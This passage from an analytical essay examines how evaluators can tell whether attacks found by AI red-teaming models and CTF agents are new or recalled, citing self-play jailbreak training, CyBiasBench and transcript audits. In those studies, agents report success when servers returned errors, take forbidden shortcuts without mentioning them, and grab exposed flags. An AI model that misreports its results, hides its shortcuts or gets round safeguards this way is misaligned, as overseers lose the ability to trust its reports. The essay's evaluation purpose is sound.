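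Paraphrases are a bigger problem. When Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the near-copies with paraphrases, the test was positive only 10% of the time, at a threshold where 5% was expected by chance. Paraphrases did affect the scores after heavier fine-tuning. But after lighter fine-tuning, a model could have been trained on a full explanation of a technique and show almost no sign of it when scored on a differently worded one.

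Duan and colleagues found the same weakness in the other direction when they changed a small fraction of the tokens in texts from the training data. The tests then classified the altered texts as unseen, often with more confidence than for texts that really were unseen. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because a reworded training text can keep its information without matching the original string.

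### Does high perplexity show that an attack is new?

If low perplexity suggested exposure, high perplexity might suggest originality. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about red-teaming in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, another model judges the result, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever side wins.

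To check whether the trained attackers had found anything new, the researchers measured how improbable the attacks were under the model the attackers were trained from, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed. They also measured diversity, or how much the attacks differed from each other in meaning.

| Attacker | Perplexity under the untrained model | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
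| Untrained model | 8.62 | 0.8320 |
| Self-play | 20.00 | 0.8661 |
| Self-play with supervised fine-tuning | 24.74 | 0.8628 |

The rise in perplexity shows only that the trained attackers write differently from the untrained model, although the paper describes it as "strong evidence of novelty". The rise is large, with the typical probability of a token falling from about 12% to 4%.

The 8.62 is an unusually low baseline because it is the untrained model's score on its own writing. Attacks from almost any other source would probably score higher, including human-written attacks in its training data. Banaei and colleagues found that training on a document once lowers its perplexity by only about 2%, so a score of 20 or 25 can't rule out that the model's training data included something very similar.

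Perplexity also mostly reflects wording. Reinforcement learning can teach an attacker to use an old trick in longer sentences or rarer words, which raises the score although the strategy hasn't changed. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Adding supervised fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless requests with the model's own answers raised the perplexity of the attacks from 20.00 to 24.74, but their diversity fell slightly. It's hard to see why this training would make attack strategies more original, but it could easily change how the model writes.

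The diversity scores don't show novelty either, since they compare the attacks only with each other. A varied set of known attacks would score well. The gain in diversity over the untrained model was also small, at about 4%. The 17.8% figure in the paper's abstract is relative to an attacker whose attacks had become repetitive during training against a fixed defender.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues did look at strategies directly. They had GPT-4o assign about 250 attacks from each method to a published list of 35 known tactics. The most common tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks from the attacker with a fixed defender, but only 29.8% of those from self-play. They summarize the spread as an effective number of strategies:

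effective number = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. If four tactics each account for a quarter of the attacks, H is 2 and the effective number is 4. Self-play scored 4.6 and the other attacker 1.9.

This is good evidence that self-play produces a wider range of strategies, but it can't show that any of them are new. GPT-4o had to classify each strategy using a list of already published tactics, so it would have put a completely new one in whichever category seemed closest.

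The researchers' remaining argument is that the defender learned to resist attacks that had previously worked. But a defender can also learn to resist an old attack that its earlier training didn't cover.

The paper is also inconsistent about its baseline perplexity of 8.62. The main text gives this as the figure for attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed defender, but the appendix gives it as the untrained model's. If the appendix is right, as its table suggests, the paper has no perplexity figure for that attacker, so we can't tell whether self-play caused the rise or whether any reinforcement learning would have done the same.

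A few controls would make the perplexity figures more informative:

- Score human-written attacks that were online long before the model's training data ended. If they also score around 20, then a score of 20 says nothing about whether an attack was in the corpus.
- Reword the untrained model's attacks without changing their strategies. If this raises the perplexity from 8.62 to 20, wording alone could explain the result.
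- Raise the untrained model's temperature until its own attacks reach the same perplexity, and check whether their strategies become any more original.
- Repeat the experiment with a model whose training data is public, and search that data for the strategies.

The last control matters most because the others can only weaken the argument from perplexity. They would not show that a strategy was missing from Llama's training data, which is secret.

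### Readers also mistake ease for familiarity

People make a similar mistake about their own memories. In *An Illusion of Memory* (1989), the psychologists Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse asked people to study a list of words and then tested which ones they recognized. Just before each test word appeared, a word flashed on the screen. When the flashed word was the same as the test word and appeared too briefly to notice, people were more likely to say that the test word had been on the list, even when it hadn't.

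The usual explanation is that the flash made the word easier to read, and people took this ease as a sign of memory. When the flash lasted long enough for people to notice it, the effect reversed. They could now attribute the ease to the flash, and became less likely to say they remembered the word.

A transcript reviewer could make the same error. An attack may seem familiar because the model explained it clearly, or because the reviewer read three similar transcripts that morning. The reviewer may then conclude that the attack appeared in the model's training data, although their own sense of familiarity has no direct connection to that data.

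The experiment used single words, so it doesn't show how often this happens with transcripts. An evaluator could find out by mixing in transcripts of attacks on newly written puzzles that rely on unpublished quirks, and asking reviewers which attacks the model had seen before. If reviewers say yes to 40% of the new ones, a yes has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5.

### When fluency is useful evidence

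Fluency is most useful as evidence that a model has seen something before when the model produces a detail it could not have worked out. A model can work out from the definition of RSA that it should take a cube root, but it can't work out a flag that is a random string of 20 letters. If an agent produces that flag on its first attempt, without access to it during the run, luck is not a realistic explanation. The same applies to an odd host name or an arbitrary file name from one particular write-up.

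An evaluator who can see token probabilities can test for such details even if the model never writes them. The evaluator takes a random detail from the write-up, such as a six-digit port label, makes up 99 alternatives of the same kind, and has the model score all 100 in the same sentence. If the model has never seen the write-up, the real detail has a 1% chance of ranking first. If the real detail would rank first half the time for a model that had seen the write-up, then a first-place ranking has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability that the model has seen the write-up from, say, 50% to 98%.

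The Hubble biographies suggest that this test can work when the training text contains enough copies of a passage. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, including 16 copies of a biography, could fill in missing personal details with nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't seen a write-up, particularly if the prompt gives little context.

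A correct first attempt at a method is harder to interpret. In the RSA puzzle, the small exponent suggests taking a cube root, so a competent engineer would also try that first. The evidence that the model has seen the method before is stronger if there were many reasonable options and the agent went straight to an unlikely one that worked. But the agent may have explored the alternatives in reasoning that the developer doesn't show, or the evaluator may be looking at the best of 50 attempts. Before drawing a conclusion, the evaluator should check all the attempts and find out whether the transcript includes the model's full reasoning.

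Comparisons are also more reliable within one type of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, their test caught 52% of the StackExchange posts that the model had seen once, while flagging about 1% of unseen posts. That is a likelihood ratio of about 52, compared with 3.8 when they used one threshold for all sources. The test caught only 5.5% of the arXiv papers that the model had seen. Short, formulaic posts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them, but comparing the model with a similar reference model removes most of this effect and leaves the effect of exposure. The same might be true of short exploit scripts, although nobody seems to have tested this.

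Groups of texts give much clearer results than single ones. With the official OLMo model as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of each pair. They needed 14 with a reference model trained with the same recipe but in a different order, and 87 with the publicly released version from before the final training stage, which is the most an outsider would normally have.

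The organizers of a CTF competition could create such pairs by writing two equally difficult versions of each puzzle, then publishing the solution to one at random and keeping the other solution private. A developer with a close reference model could then test whether the published solutions, as a group, were in a new model's training data. The test would not show which solutions the model had used in a particular run.

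## Comparing strategies instead of wording

An agent that writes its own script for the cube-root trick is using an old attack, even though the script's wording is new. To find out whether an attack is known, an evaluator has to reduce the transcript to a strategy and compare it with strategies other people have used. This takes more work than a text search and requires judgement at several points, but renaming a variable no longer changes the result.

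### Turning a transcript into a strategy

The comparison has five steps:

1. Remove the material that the agent quoted from the task, tool results and web pages.
2. Divide the rest into actions, such as running a calculation or sending a request.
3. Label the technique behind each action, using a public taxonomy where possible.
4. Keep the labels in order.
5. Compare the sequence with a library of known strategies that gives a date for each one.

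Besides removing quoted text, the evaluator should mark any technique that the task or a tool result suggested before the agent used it. Removing quotes doesn't catch an agent that opens a write-up and follows its strategy using commands the agent wrote itself.

People who publish solutions usually leave out most of their failed attempts, while an agent's transcript contains all of them, so the agent can look original merely because its record is complete. It helps to keep two sequences, one with everything the agent tried and one with only the steps that led to the result.

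The labels should describe what the agent did, not what it reported. In *CyBiasBench*, Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026) had five agents attack deliberately vulnerable web applications and recorded every request the agents sent. The agents' final reports often disagreed with this record. In some cases, an agent claimed success although the server had returned an error.

Several public taxonomies supply labels for different things. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues how intruders behave in computer networks. It groups their techniques by tactic, meaning the aim a technique serves, such as keeping access to a machine. CAPEC lists attack patterns, and CWE lists weaknesses in software and hardware.

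A CWE number therefore identifies the flaw, not the method. In the RSA puzzle, taking the cube root and encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on are different strategies, but both work because the message has no random padding. Both would get CWE-780, the number for RSA without a standard form of random padding. Factoring 187 exploits a different weakness, a key that is too short.

Taxonomies also change, and a technique with no label in one version may have one in the next. An evaluator should therefore cite a technique by both its number and the version of the catalogue. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install themselves on a system and stay there, does this for a technique from version 17 of ATT&CK.

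### Who assigns the labels

Lim and colleagues used fixed rules to sort the requests into ten attack families, so the same request always gets the same label. They took 101 rules from a set written for web firewalls and added 66 of their own. Three security experts also labelled a sample of 500 requests by hand. Their agreement averaged 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This high agreement suggests that the ten families are clear to specialists, but it doesn't show how often the rules were right.

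Rules work well for web requests, which have a regular format. They would work poorly for a red-team conversation, where the same technique can be worded in any way, so a person or a model has to read the conversation. Milner and colleagues, for instance, used two models from different developers to judge their CTF transcripts.

New techniques are likely to get lost no matter who or what does the labelling. In *CyBiasBench*, Lim and colleagues put any request that matches no rule into a category called "others" and leave that category out of their attack statistics. Most of these requests are harmless, such as loading pages and images, but some resemble attacks and show signs too weak to trigger a rule. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of which known attacks agents prefer, but an evaluator looking for originality should read them first, because an uncatalogued technique would end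 up there. If the labeller must always choose from a list, as GPT-4o did with the self-play attacks, no unrecognized attacks are set aside for the evaluator to check.

### The fineness of the labels can decide the verdict

Suppose the library contains only the plain cube-root trick, and an agent solves the ciphertext 29 by adding 187 before it takes the root. Whether this strategy is already in the library depends on how finely the evaluator labels it:

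| Label for the agent's method | In the library? |
|---|---|
| Breaking a cipher by mathematics | Yes |
| Exploiting unpadded RSA | Yes |
| Adding the modulus, then taking a root | No |
| Adding 187, then taking the cube root of 216 | No |

The broadest label would match almost any attack on any cipher, while the finest would match nothing, not even a published solution that uses the same method on different numbers. The useful levels are in between, but the two middle rows still give different results.

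Real taxonomies cause the same problem. Lim and colleagues list each of their ten families with its CWE number and its category in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection have separate CWE numbers but share one OWASP category, Injection. If a library contains only SQL injection, an agent that uses cross-site scripting is using a new strategy under the CWE labels but a known one under the OWASP labels.

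The choice of labels can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose one agent splits its attempts equally among those three families, and another splits its own equally between SQL injection and attacks on the login system. The first agent uses more kinds of attack when the labels are the ten families (three versus two), but fewer when they are OWASP categories (one versus two).

The right level depends on the purpose. A defender might group attacks that the same fix would stop, which puts both versions of the cube-root trick together because random padding blocks them both. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent reasoned its way to the extra addition needs the finer label. The evaluator should choose the level before reading the transcripts and also report the result at neighbouring levels, so that readers can see whether the verdict changes from "known" to "new" between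 two reasonable levels.

### Scoring the RSA puzzle

With labels in place, two simple scores show how close a transcript is to a library entry. One compares the sets of techniques:

shared techniques = techniques in both / techniques in either

The other compares their order. It uses the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, even with other steps in between:

shared order = length of that series / length of the longer sequence

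Suppose the library entry is "notice the small exponent, take the root, encrypt the result to confirm it". Four transcripts would score as follows:

| Transcript | Steps | Shared techniques | Shared order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written script | Exponent, root, confirm | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Answer before method | Confirm, root, exponent | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Ciphertext 29 | Exponent, root, add modulus, root, confirm | 3/4 | 3/5 |
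| Factoring | Factor, find private exponent, decrypt | 0 | 0 |

The script with unusual variable names now matches the library entry completely, which is the right result and one that n-novelty could not deliver.

The second transcript shows why order matters. The agent first confirms that 5 is correct, and only then computes a root and mentions the exponent. It uses the same techniques as the course notes, but it seems to have had the answer before the method. It may have recalled or guessed the answer and added the calculation afterwards to justify it.

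Factoring scores 0 against this entry but would match another exactly, because textbooks explain how the intended recipient decrypts. The evaluator must therefore score a transcript against every entry in the library and keep the highest score. If the library is missing known strategies, a low highest score is weaker evidence that the attack is original.

### How surprising is the strategy?

A match with the library doesn't show whether the strategy is common or obscure. Surprisal does, by turning the share of known solutions that use a strategy into bits:

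surprisal = −log₂ p

Suppose an evaluator has collected 1,000 published solutions to small-exponent RSA puzzles. If 400 use a particular sequence, p is 0.4 and the surprisal is 1.3 bits. If only one uses it, p is 0.001 and the surprisal is 10 bits. Each extra bit means the sequence is half as common.

The surprisal of a strategy differs from the perplexity that Liu, Jiang and colleagues reported for their self-play attackers, because an oddly worded attack can have high perplexity even when its strategy has a surprisal of only 1.3 bits.

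A strategy that appears in none of the 1,000 solutions has no finite surprisal by this formula, because p is 0. But its true share may not be 0. If the true share were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would still miss the strategy about 5% of the time. So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the surprisal is at least 8.4 bits. Doubling the number of solutions would raise this minimum by only one bit.

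Length inflates the score as well. The surprisal of a sequence is the sum of the surprisals of its steps, each given the steps before it:

surprisal = Σ −log₂ p(stepᵢ | earlier steps)

If an attack has ten steps and half of all solvers would choose each one, every step adds one bit, for a total of 10 bits. An attack with a single step that only one solver in a thousand would take scores about the same. Reporting the most surprising step along with the total helps distinguish a rare idea from a long series of ordinary choices.

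The score also depends on which solutions the evaluator counts. Adding the modulus may be rare across all small-exponent puzzles but routine in those where the plain cube root fails. If half of the solvers use it on those puzzles, its surprisal drops from 10 bits to 1. A fair comparison uses solutions to puzzles of the same kind. Even then, published solutions are a biased sample, because few people write up a method that many others have already described.

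### New technique, new combination or new target

A strategy that doesn't match the library can be new in different ways, and people who claim "the model found a new attack" often don't say which they mean.

| What is new | In the RSA puzzle | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The known cube-root trick, used on a modulus that nobody has published | The target is absent from the library, but the full sequence of techniques is there |
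| Combination | Adding the modulus before taking the root, if solvers have described both steps but never together | Each technique is in the library, but the sequence is not |
| Technique | A way to recover the message that uses no step in the library | At least one step has no match at any reasonable level of labelling |

Applying a known strategy to a new target is the weakest form of originality, although it can matter most to the target's owner. An agent that finds a textbook flaw in a widely used program has discovered a new vulnerability by a known strategy. Reports of new vulnerabilities are therefore weak evidence of whether a model's strategies are original.

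When an attack develops over many attempts, the evaluator can trace its lineage by recording which earlier versions each version builds on and what changed. Suppose a model plays guessing games with the marmalade target. In its second attempt it allows more guesses, which only tunes a setting. In its third it borrows the halving of possible answers from a separate attempt, which is recombination. A step in the fourth that appears in no earlier version may be a new idea. *Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) traced the lineage of attack methods designed by AI agents and found that most progress came from recombination and tuning, while new ideas were rare.

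Lineage tracing gives direct evidence of recombination, because the parents are in the record. It gives weaker evidence of invention, because the record starts when the run starts and a step without a parent may have come from the model's training.

### Go as a test case

Measures of strategic novelty are easier to assess where past strategies are well recorded. The board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, has one of the best records. Databases list the moves and dates of professional games, but no similar record exists for attacks.

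In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to the program, wrote on Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it, a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

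The program could make this estimate because, as Google DeepMind explains, it had learned how people play from thousands of expert games before it improved by playing against itself. A model trained on human solutions could similarly estimate how likely a person would be to use a given attack strategy. It would give a probability even to a strategy that no solver in the collection had used, but the evaluator would have to check that its very low probabilities are accurate.

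A search for the exact sequence of moves would not have singled out move 37. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* that 99% of games differ from all earlier games by move 21. By move 37, almost any move, even a dull one, continues a sequence that nobody has played.

How original a strategy appears also depends on how specific the labels are. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a standard technique in which a player places a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. The move would count as ordinary if labeled "shoulder hit" but as almost unheard of if labeled "shoulder hit on the fifth line in this kind of position."

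Surprisal doesn't show who or what could have found a move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* presents move 37 as an example of knowledge that only machines had. But according to the AlphaGo team's account of the match, reproduced by History of Information, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The two moves are equally surprising by this measure, and a person found one of them. Many terrible moves would be just as improbable, so the score needs a separate check on quality.

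Low surprisal doesn't show recall either. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that it beat an earlier version by 89 games to 11. When AlphaGo Zero plays a common opening that people have used for centuries, it can't have copied it from a human game. For a language model, we seldom know enough about the training data to rule out copying.

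### Did human players become more original?

Shin and colleagues asked whether programs like AlphaGo had changed the way professionals play. They analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and looked for the point in each game where the sequence of moves first became new. Because they studied only the first 60 moves, they defined novelty as

Novelty Index = 60 − number of the first new move

A game scores 50 if its first nine moves have occurred together before and the tenth makes the sequence new. The score is higher if the sequence becomes new earlier.

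Scores tended to fall over the decades, since a growing record leaves fewer early sequences unplayed. After 2016 they rose sharply, as players departed from known sequences sooner even though there were more of them than ever.

The researchers also measured the quality of each move with KataGo, a program stronger than any human. They compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. Before the new programs arrived, the moves that made a game new were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.52 points, to about 0.09. The researchers write in the abstract that novel moves "became associated with higher decision quality", which is true compared with earlier novel moves, although the later ones were still slightly worse than other moves.

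The players might have memorized what the programs showed them, in which case their moves would be new to the human record but not their own ideas. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. Quality also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would no longer help.

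In the test most useful for our purposes, they generated 600,000 moves of the program playing against itself, added them to the database as if they had been played just before the programs appeared, and recalculated which human moves were new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. This makes wholesale copying of openings unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because players could have studied games that were not in the added sample. An evaluator who adds post-training data or model-written solutions to a library of attacks faces the same limit.

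A coarser measure gives a different result for the same history. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) compared only the first two moves of 118,348 games from the same database, played from 1600 to 2024. He first rotated and reflected the games so that equivalent openings would match, just as an evaluator replaces host names before comparing attacks. By this measure, AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly, and their diversity has recently declined.

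The two results are compatible. Professionals had tried the sensible first two moves long ago, so Beheim's measure mostly tracks which known openings are popular. Shin and colleagues' measure detects departures a few moves later. Depending on which study they read, someone could conclude that AI had made Go players more original or that it had hardly affected them.

### Dates and independent discovery

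What counts as surprising also changes with time. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a study in which an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human Go games. Its choices matched the players' more often over time, and the agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such programs became public. A move that was surprising in 2016 could be ordinary a few years later, so its surprisal has to be calculated from games played before it.

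For attacks, the date of a library entry also limits how the model could have got the strategy. If someone published the strategy before the model's training data ended, the model may have recalled it. If it appeared after that but before the run, the model could have looked it up or received it in the prompt. If it appeared only after the run, neither explanation works unless the strategy was available from a private source. The relevant date is when the strategy first became available anywhere, which may be months before the paper that made it famous.

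People often discover the same thing at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), OpenAI's paper on an automated red-teaming model, calls one of the model's attacks "independently novel" although another group also discovered it. Such a claim is about what caused a discovery, so it needs evidence that neither side's work reached the other.

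Independence is also harder to establish for models than for people. Two models trained on much of the same web text may produce the same attack because both drew on the same documents. The match could also mean the idea was fairly obvious to anyone with the right background, which would count against calling it an invention.

### Variety is not originality

Researchers often report how much a model's attacks differ from each other. This is useful for testing a defence, because a defender exposed to only one kind of attack may fail against others. But, as with the self-play attackers, differences between attacks don't show whether the attacks are new.

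Three invented attackers make the difference clear. The table uses Liu, Jiang and colleagues' effective number of strategies.

| Attacker | Effective number of strategies | Share already in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the same guessing game as a pirate, a teacher and a quiz host | 1 | 100% |
| Uses eight textbook strategies equally | 8 | 100% |
| Repeats one strategy that nobody has published | 1 | 0% |

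The least varied attacker can be the most original. Variety also depends on what the evaluator compares. The pirate, the teacher and the quiz host use very different words, so they look varied when the evaluator compares wording, even though all three play the same guessing game.

*NRT-Bench* (2026) is a collection of attacks on AI operators in simulated control rooms. One model generated all the attacks, and its strategies fall into four broad families. That count gives limited information about how varied the attacks are, and finding out whether any family is new would require comparing all four with earlier work.

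### Which attacks do agents prefer?

*CyBiasBench* has the most detailed measurements of variety in agents' attacks. Lim and colleagues ran 630 sessions. In 180 of them, the agents chose their own attacks on three web applications under four versions of the prompt. In the other 450, the prompt told the agent to concentrate on one of the ten families. The table shows averages for the free-choice sessions, except that the second column combines all of an agent's attempts.

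| Agent | Most used family overall | Families tried per session | Entropy (bits) | Share of the top family in a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Information disclosure, 25.3% | 7.8 | 2.61 | 32.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | SQL injection, 23.9% | 7.2 | 2.38 | 34.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | Authentication bypass, 21.6% | 7.7 | 2.20 | 45.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | Information disclosure, 31.5% | 4.1 | 1.65 | 50.7% |
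| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SQL injection, 22.7% | 3.1 | 1.12 | 66.6% |

The entropy figures correspond to about six equally used families per session for Claude and about two for Gemini. In a typical Gemini session, two thirds of the attempts belonged to a single family. Across all its sessions, however, no family accounted for more than 22.7% of attempts, a lower maximum than Claude's, so Gemini evidently concentrated on different families in different sessions. An evaluator who measured variety within each session would therefore rank the two agents very differently from one who pooled all the sessions.

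The paper describes the preferences as largely stable across prompts. On average, changing the prompt altered an agent's mix of attacks less than switching to another agent did. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical, was 0.038 for prompts and 0.054 for agents. A simple classifier also identified the agent from its mix in 65% of sessions, compared with 20% for guessing.

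Changing the target had a much larger effect. The same agent's mix differed by an average of 0.217 between two applications, which is more than the gap between agents on any single application. On Juice Shop, a training application full of textbook flaws, the agents behaved so similarly that the prompt mattered more than the choice of agent. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim accordingly. The reference frequencies used to calculate surprisal therefore have to come from similar targets. Otherwise, an agent's ideas may seem unusual only because the application is unusual.

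For four of the five agents, sessions with more variety (higher entropy) were not detectably more successful. The exception was Codex, which had the lowest success rate and did better when it tried more families.

When the prompt asked for a particular attack family, agents tended to comply more if they already favoured it, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Lim and colleagues call this "bias momentum". The targets may explain part of it, because agents would rarely attempt a family with few openings in these applications, whether or not the prompt asked for it. Every agent's average success rate fell under these instructions, by 0.8 to 13.6 percentage points.

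The study doesn't establish that the agents prefer certain attacks because they read about them most in training. The researchers say they can't tell whether the habits come from pretraining, later training, the prompts or the test environment. The entropy scores don't measure originality either, since all ten families are standard entries in public catalogues.

### When the wording varies but the approach does not

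Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on whatever works, and their word choices become more predictable as training goes on. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two corrections for this in a controlled comparison. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. The first had no correction, the second received a bonus for keeping its next-token choices uncertain, and the third used a method that rebalances the training updates for the same purpose. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every test objective.

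| Measure | No correction | Uncertainty bonus | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding diversity (higher means more varied meaning) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences an attack shares with the others, and embedding diversity is the average distance between the attacks' embeddings. The bonus made the attacks more varied by both measures but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. However, when the researchers read samples, they found that only the framing had changed and the underlying approach was the same. The rebalanced updates changed little except token entropy.

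Two standard measures of diversity rose even though the strategy did not change. The embedding score is more worrying because it is supposed to capture meaning. It counted the new framing as new meaning, much as the embedding models in Rashid and Kellis's household test matched the names of objects but not the procedure.

The evidence about the approach itself is less precise than the table because it rests on reading samples, without counts for each strategy or a measure of agreement between readers. The training may also have encouraged the uniformity. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, the attacker's prompt describes a strategy, and part of the attacker's reward depends on following that description. An attacker that sticks to one approach is therefore partly following the strategy in its prompt.

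Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding a reward for strategies that differ from the attacker's earlier ones. This is more likely to produce real variety because it would act on the strategy and not just on the tokens. But the attacker could earn the whole reward by using the strategies in a published catalogue one after another.

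## How agents reach the answer in cybersecurity tests

In most CTF tests, an agent gets full credit for submitting the correct flag, however it found it. It may have carried out the attack, found the flag in a file that the organizers forgot to remove, copied it from a published solution or remembered it from training. Several groups now audit transcripts to tell these cases apart. These audits can often establish whether an agent got the flag by carrying out the attack, but they reveal much less about where its strategy came from.

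### Reconstructing a run

CTF-ABACUS, the auditing system that Milner and colleagues built, reduces each transcript to a record of how the agent got the flag. It works in five steps:

1. Put the agent's steps in order. Each step is an action, such as a command, together with what the agent observed as a result. The agent program in the study, D-CIPHER, has a planner that delegates work to helpers, so the system inserts each helper's steps at the point where the planner delegated the task.
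2. Label each step with a technique and a phase of the attack, such as gathering information or analysing weaknesses.
3. Find the first real exploit, which is the first step that takes advantage of a weakness in the target.
4. Find where the flag first appears and whether it came from the target's environment, an outside source or the agent's own reasoning.
5. Assign a provenance label, based on the flag's source and on whether the exploit came first.

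Suppose an agent's first real exploit comes at step 30. The run counts as a genuine solve if the flag first appears in the target's reply at step 31, but not if it had already appeared in a configuration file at step 12, even if the exploit was flawless.

The RSA puzzle, with its answer of 5, could produce most of the labels:

| What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|
| Runs a script that takes the cube root of 125 and prints 5 | Genuine solve |
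| Calculates the cube root in its written reasoning, without running anything | Derived |
| Opens a leftover file that contains the answer | Exposed (the paper's term is "undemonstrated exploit") |
| Finds a published solution online and submits its answer | Looked up |
| Writes that this is a famous puzzle and the answer is 5 | Recalled |

The rule relies on the exploit coming before the flag, which doesn't prove that the exploit produced the flag. An agent might carry out a real exploit that yields nothing useful, then find an exposed flag by chance ten steps later, and the rule would still count this as a genuine solve.

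### How reliable are the labels?

A program can find the flag's first appearance, but recognizing the first real exploit takes judgement. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore judged every run separately. Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the six models tested, so a second judge from another developer guards against favouritism. The results below use Claude's labels.

Security researchers then judged 92 runs without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with the system on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the exposed flags. These percentages fit 72 of 77 runs and 13 of 15. With only 15 runs behind the second figure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

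People also reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning. They classified 115 as derived and 9 as recalled. Of the other three, one had leaked from the run's own context, one was a lucky guess and one was unclear.

The distinction between derived and recalled flags is probably the least reliable, because the reviewers had only the agent's written reasoning to go on. An agent that remembers a flag and writes a plausible calculation before it would pass as having derived it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models often took a forbidden shortcut without discussing it in their reasoning. Those tests concerned cheating, not memory, but a model could just as easily not mention that it remembered a flag, so the true number of recalled flags may well be higher than nine.

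### Where 1,056 flags came from

The six models attempted 240 challenges from four public collections, for a total of 1,435 attempts, each with a $3 limit on model costs. They recovered 1,056 flags:

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
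| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposure was almost nine times as common as recall and lookup combined, so most of the unsupported flags seem to come from puzzles that failed to hide the flag. Replacing old puzzles with new ones would not help if the new ones also left their flags exposed.

Some of the 151 may be legitimate solutions to easy puzzles. In a beginner's challenge, finding and reading a file can be the whole exercise, and Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut in such cases.

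The share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6% in the CTFTiny collection to 31.0% in Cybench. In 40.3% of the 196 challenges for which at least one model recovered the flag, some models executed an attack and others got the flag another way. An evaluator therefore can't check a challenge once and then trust every solve of it.

When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the ranking of the models changed. This strict score gives no credit for flags derived by reasoning alone, so all six models scored zero on a reverse-engineering challenge where they had worked out the flag that way. For a puzzle like the RSA one, where the whole difficulty is mathematical, it makes more sense to count derivations as solves.

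### Why a keyword search is not enough

Reconstructing every run takes a lot of work, so Milner and colleagues tested some easier methods. The simplest finds where the flag first appeared and uses keywords to classify the command that produced it. The aim is to identify runs in which the agent did not execute an attack.

This detector had an F1 score of only 0.28. In terms of counts, the score is

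F1 = 2 × correct flags / (runs flagged + runs to find)

The reported rates are consistent with a detector that flagged 300 runs, 83 of them correctly, when 286 should have been flagged. Its F1 score would then be 166/586, or 0.28. Flagging every run would have scored 0.43.

They also tried summaries of whole runs, such as how often the agent used each kind of tool or technique. The best summary had an AUC of 0.617 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for separating runs with an executed attack from runs without one.

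These methods fail because the same command can be part of a legitimate analysis or a shortcut to the answer. Listing the readable text in a program file is a normal way to start analysing it, but it may also reveal a flag that the author left there. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) gives an example from software repair, where an agent is expected to read the project's files but not a copy of the official fix stored among them.

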